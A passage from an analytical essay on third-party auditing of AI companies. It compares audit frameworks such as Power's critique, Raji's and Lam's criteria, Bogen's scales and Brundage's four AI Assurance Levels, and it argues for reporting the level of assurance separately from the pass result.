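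In all three cases, the company was deceiving people. The three conditions do not require that the auditor be able to detect deception, which is probably their most serious omission.

### When audits become rituals

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, offers a broader explanation for such failures in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argues that auditors often cannot examine an organisation's work directly, so they examine its systems for controlling that work instead. The organisation then produces the documents, committees and targets that auditors can check. Verma and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which Power calls auditing "an active process of making things auditable". The audit may comfort the public without revealing much about the work, and when a scandal follows, the usual response is more auditing.

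PIP fits this description closely, because TÜV checked a quality system on paper while the factory used the wrong gel. Raji and colleagues also cite an analysis of factory inspections carried out by the accounting firm PwC, which found that the inspectors had missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand. In another study they cite, of 205 English hospitals, patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. The inspections may have done some good, but patients admitted at other times might not have benefited.

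Lam and colleagues discuss Power's related idea of a "regress of mistrust", in which each auditor needs another auditor to vouch for it. The PCAOB is one such extra layer.

There is evidence that the extra layer improves audits. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that PCAOB inspections raised audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market, and the back-checks in Gujarat also seem to have made auditors more honest. Power's criticism is most convincing when nobody in the chain compares the records with the thing they describe. For example, if an AI developer's auditor confirmed only that a safety committee had met and signed a form, the audit report could be accurate even if the model was unsafe.

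### Four other lists

Other researchers have proposed their own requirements for a good audit. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, covering everything from organic food to nursing homes, and identified five features that designers must decide on:

- how to choose whom to audit and for what
- how to keep the auditor independent
- what access and legal protection the auditor gets
- how to train, accredit and guide auditors
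- what must happen after the audit

They warn that a third-party audit can amount to a first-party one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards.

Lam and colleagues want an audit to use public criteria, measure compliance with a law or similar framework, employ accredited auditors and publish at least some results. All six researchers are affiliated with BABL AI, a company that performs such audits. Requiring accreditation is reasonable, but it could also protect established firms from competition.

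Bogen offers two scales instead of a list. One is the auditor's independence, from low to high. The other is how narrow the question is. For the hiring tool, the second scale might look like this:

| Scope | Example |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Ask applicants and recruiters what could go wrong |
| Structured | Work through an agreed list of possible harms |
| Focused | Investigate discrimination using several methods |
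| Specific | Calculate the impact ratio for each group |

A specific question is easier to enforce, but it can miss harms nobody thought to include. Bogen concludes that no single kind of assessment can serve every purpose, and recommends using broad inquiries to decide which narrow tests to run. On this view, *Gender Shades* and a yearly compliance audit serve different purposes, so neither should be judged by how well it does the other's job.

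Brundage and colleagues give the longest list, with eight principles for auditing frontier AI companies. They say auditors should cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors should also examine the whole organisation, monitor it continuously, use rigorous methods, report clearly and state how confident they are. To do this, they need independence, expertise, and deep and secure access.

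### What the other lists add

The longer lists contain five important requirements that the three conditions lack: access, competence, disclosure, consequences and renewal.

Access and competence affect whether an auditor can reach the right answer. An independent auditor who follows a good standard can still fail if the company withholds relevant data. Every scheme that Raji and colleagues surveyed gave auditors some access to confidential information. Davis and colleagues describe poor access as a major constraint on AI audits, but do not make access one of their conditions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do.

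On competence, Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent. The evidence for government licensing is much weaker. Several studies of accountants found that the strictness of licensing requirements made no meaningful difference to quality. Training auditors and checking their work therefore seem more promising than making the profession harder to enter.

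Disclosure and consequences affect whether an accurate audit does any good. If a company can hide an unfavorable report, an honest auditor will not protect the public. But publishing everything can expose trade secrets, and simple public grades can mislead. One study of restaurant hygiene grades in ten places found that inspectors gave inflated and inconsistent grades, and that the scheme diverted them from more serious hazards. Raji and colleagues recommend a register of audit results, with summaries for the public or for people the register's managers have approved. As a compromise, the PCAOB keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

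Renewal determines how long readers can rely on an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose withdrawing outdated findings automatically, which has precedents in aviation and information security. But experts have not agreed on how large a change to an AI system should trigger a new review. A low threshold could require constant audits, while a high one could let a company make many small changes that together matter a great deal without a new review.

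Raji and colleagues' question of whom to audit also deserves more attention. A perfect audit method would not have helped New York applicants whose employers never commissioned an audit. Raji and colleagues suggest a national system for reporting AI incidents, like those for medicines and aircraft, to help regulators decide where to look. The system would need to adjust for some communities complaining less than others about the same problem.

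### The four AI Assurance Levels

The three conditions give a yes-or-no answer, whereas the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much an auditor has checked and how much they have taken on trust. The cost and readiness figures below are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor could miss | Cost | Readiness |
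|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system from outside | The company's statements are largely true | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| 2: moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
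| 3: high | Several years, with full access to models and safety decisions | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult, but possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous, with several audit teams and surprise inspections | Almost nothing about the company's honesty | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Not feasible, but possibly late 2027 |

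At the first level, an auditor might report that it found no sign in three weeks of tests that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor might repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. At the third, the auditor must be able to observe major training runs continuously and be paid by someone other than the company.

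At the fourth level, which is modeled on arms control, auditors would check tamper-evident records, take apart samples of hardware and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that first-level audits would not count as audits by some other industries' standards.

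The levels cover deception, which the three conditions do not. An audit could satisfy all three conditions even if the auditor took the company's word for most of the evidence. A reader told that the audit was at the first or second level would know that it was not designed to catch a determined fraud.

But the levels combine several things that can vary separately. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, had much of the access expected at the second level but covered only one area of risk. The separate scales in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* make such differences easier to see. The paper also calls for important records to state what they cover and exclude, since an authentic log of half a company's models is not evidence about the other half.

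### A pass or a grade?

A pass is useful when someone has to make a decision, such as whether to let a company sell a product, and it is easy to enforce. But it doesn't show how likely the auditor was to find a problem.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten AI products has a serious fault and auditors never fail a sound product. A thorough audit catches 90% of the faults and a superficial one catches 30%. If *f* is the share of products with a fault and *d* is the share of faults that the audit catches, the chance that a product which passed still has a fault is

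*f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*).

The risk is about 1% after the thorough audit and 7% after the superficial one. Without any audit it would be 10%, so the buyer learns little from a superficial pass. If both products carry the same label, the buyer cannot tell which one is riskier.

A yes-or-no test of independence might treat the audits of two hiring companies, HireVue and Pymetrics, alike because both companies contracted with outside auditors. Bogen describes how HireVue made people accept a legal agreement before they could read the results of an audit of one of its products. Pymetrics paid a university for its audit before the researchers delivered their findings, but the researchers published the contract and budget, and the company could remove only proprietary information, which did not include the findings. Critics still saw a conflict of interest. A scale of independence could give Pymetrics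 some credit for its safeguards without treating its auditors as fully independent.

Scales can mislead too, especially when their categories are vague. Bogen discusses New York's hiring audits under "high independence", even though employers choose and pay the auditors. An audit's level describes how confident the auditor is, and an auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. If the company advertised its "level 2" audit, customers might still think its product was fairly safe.

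Accountants avoid some of this confusion by reporting the level of assurance and the conclusion separately. An AI auditor could likewise report, "The company met these criteria, and we checked at level 2, which assumes that it did not deceive us." A regulator could then require both a pass and a minimum level, with a higher minimum for products that could do more damage.
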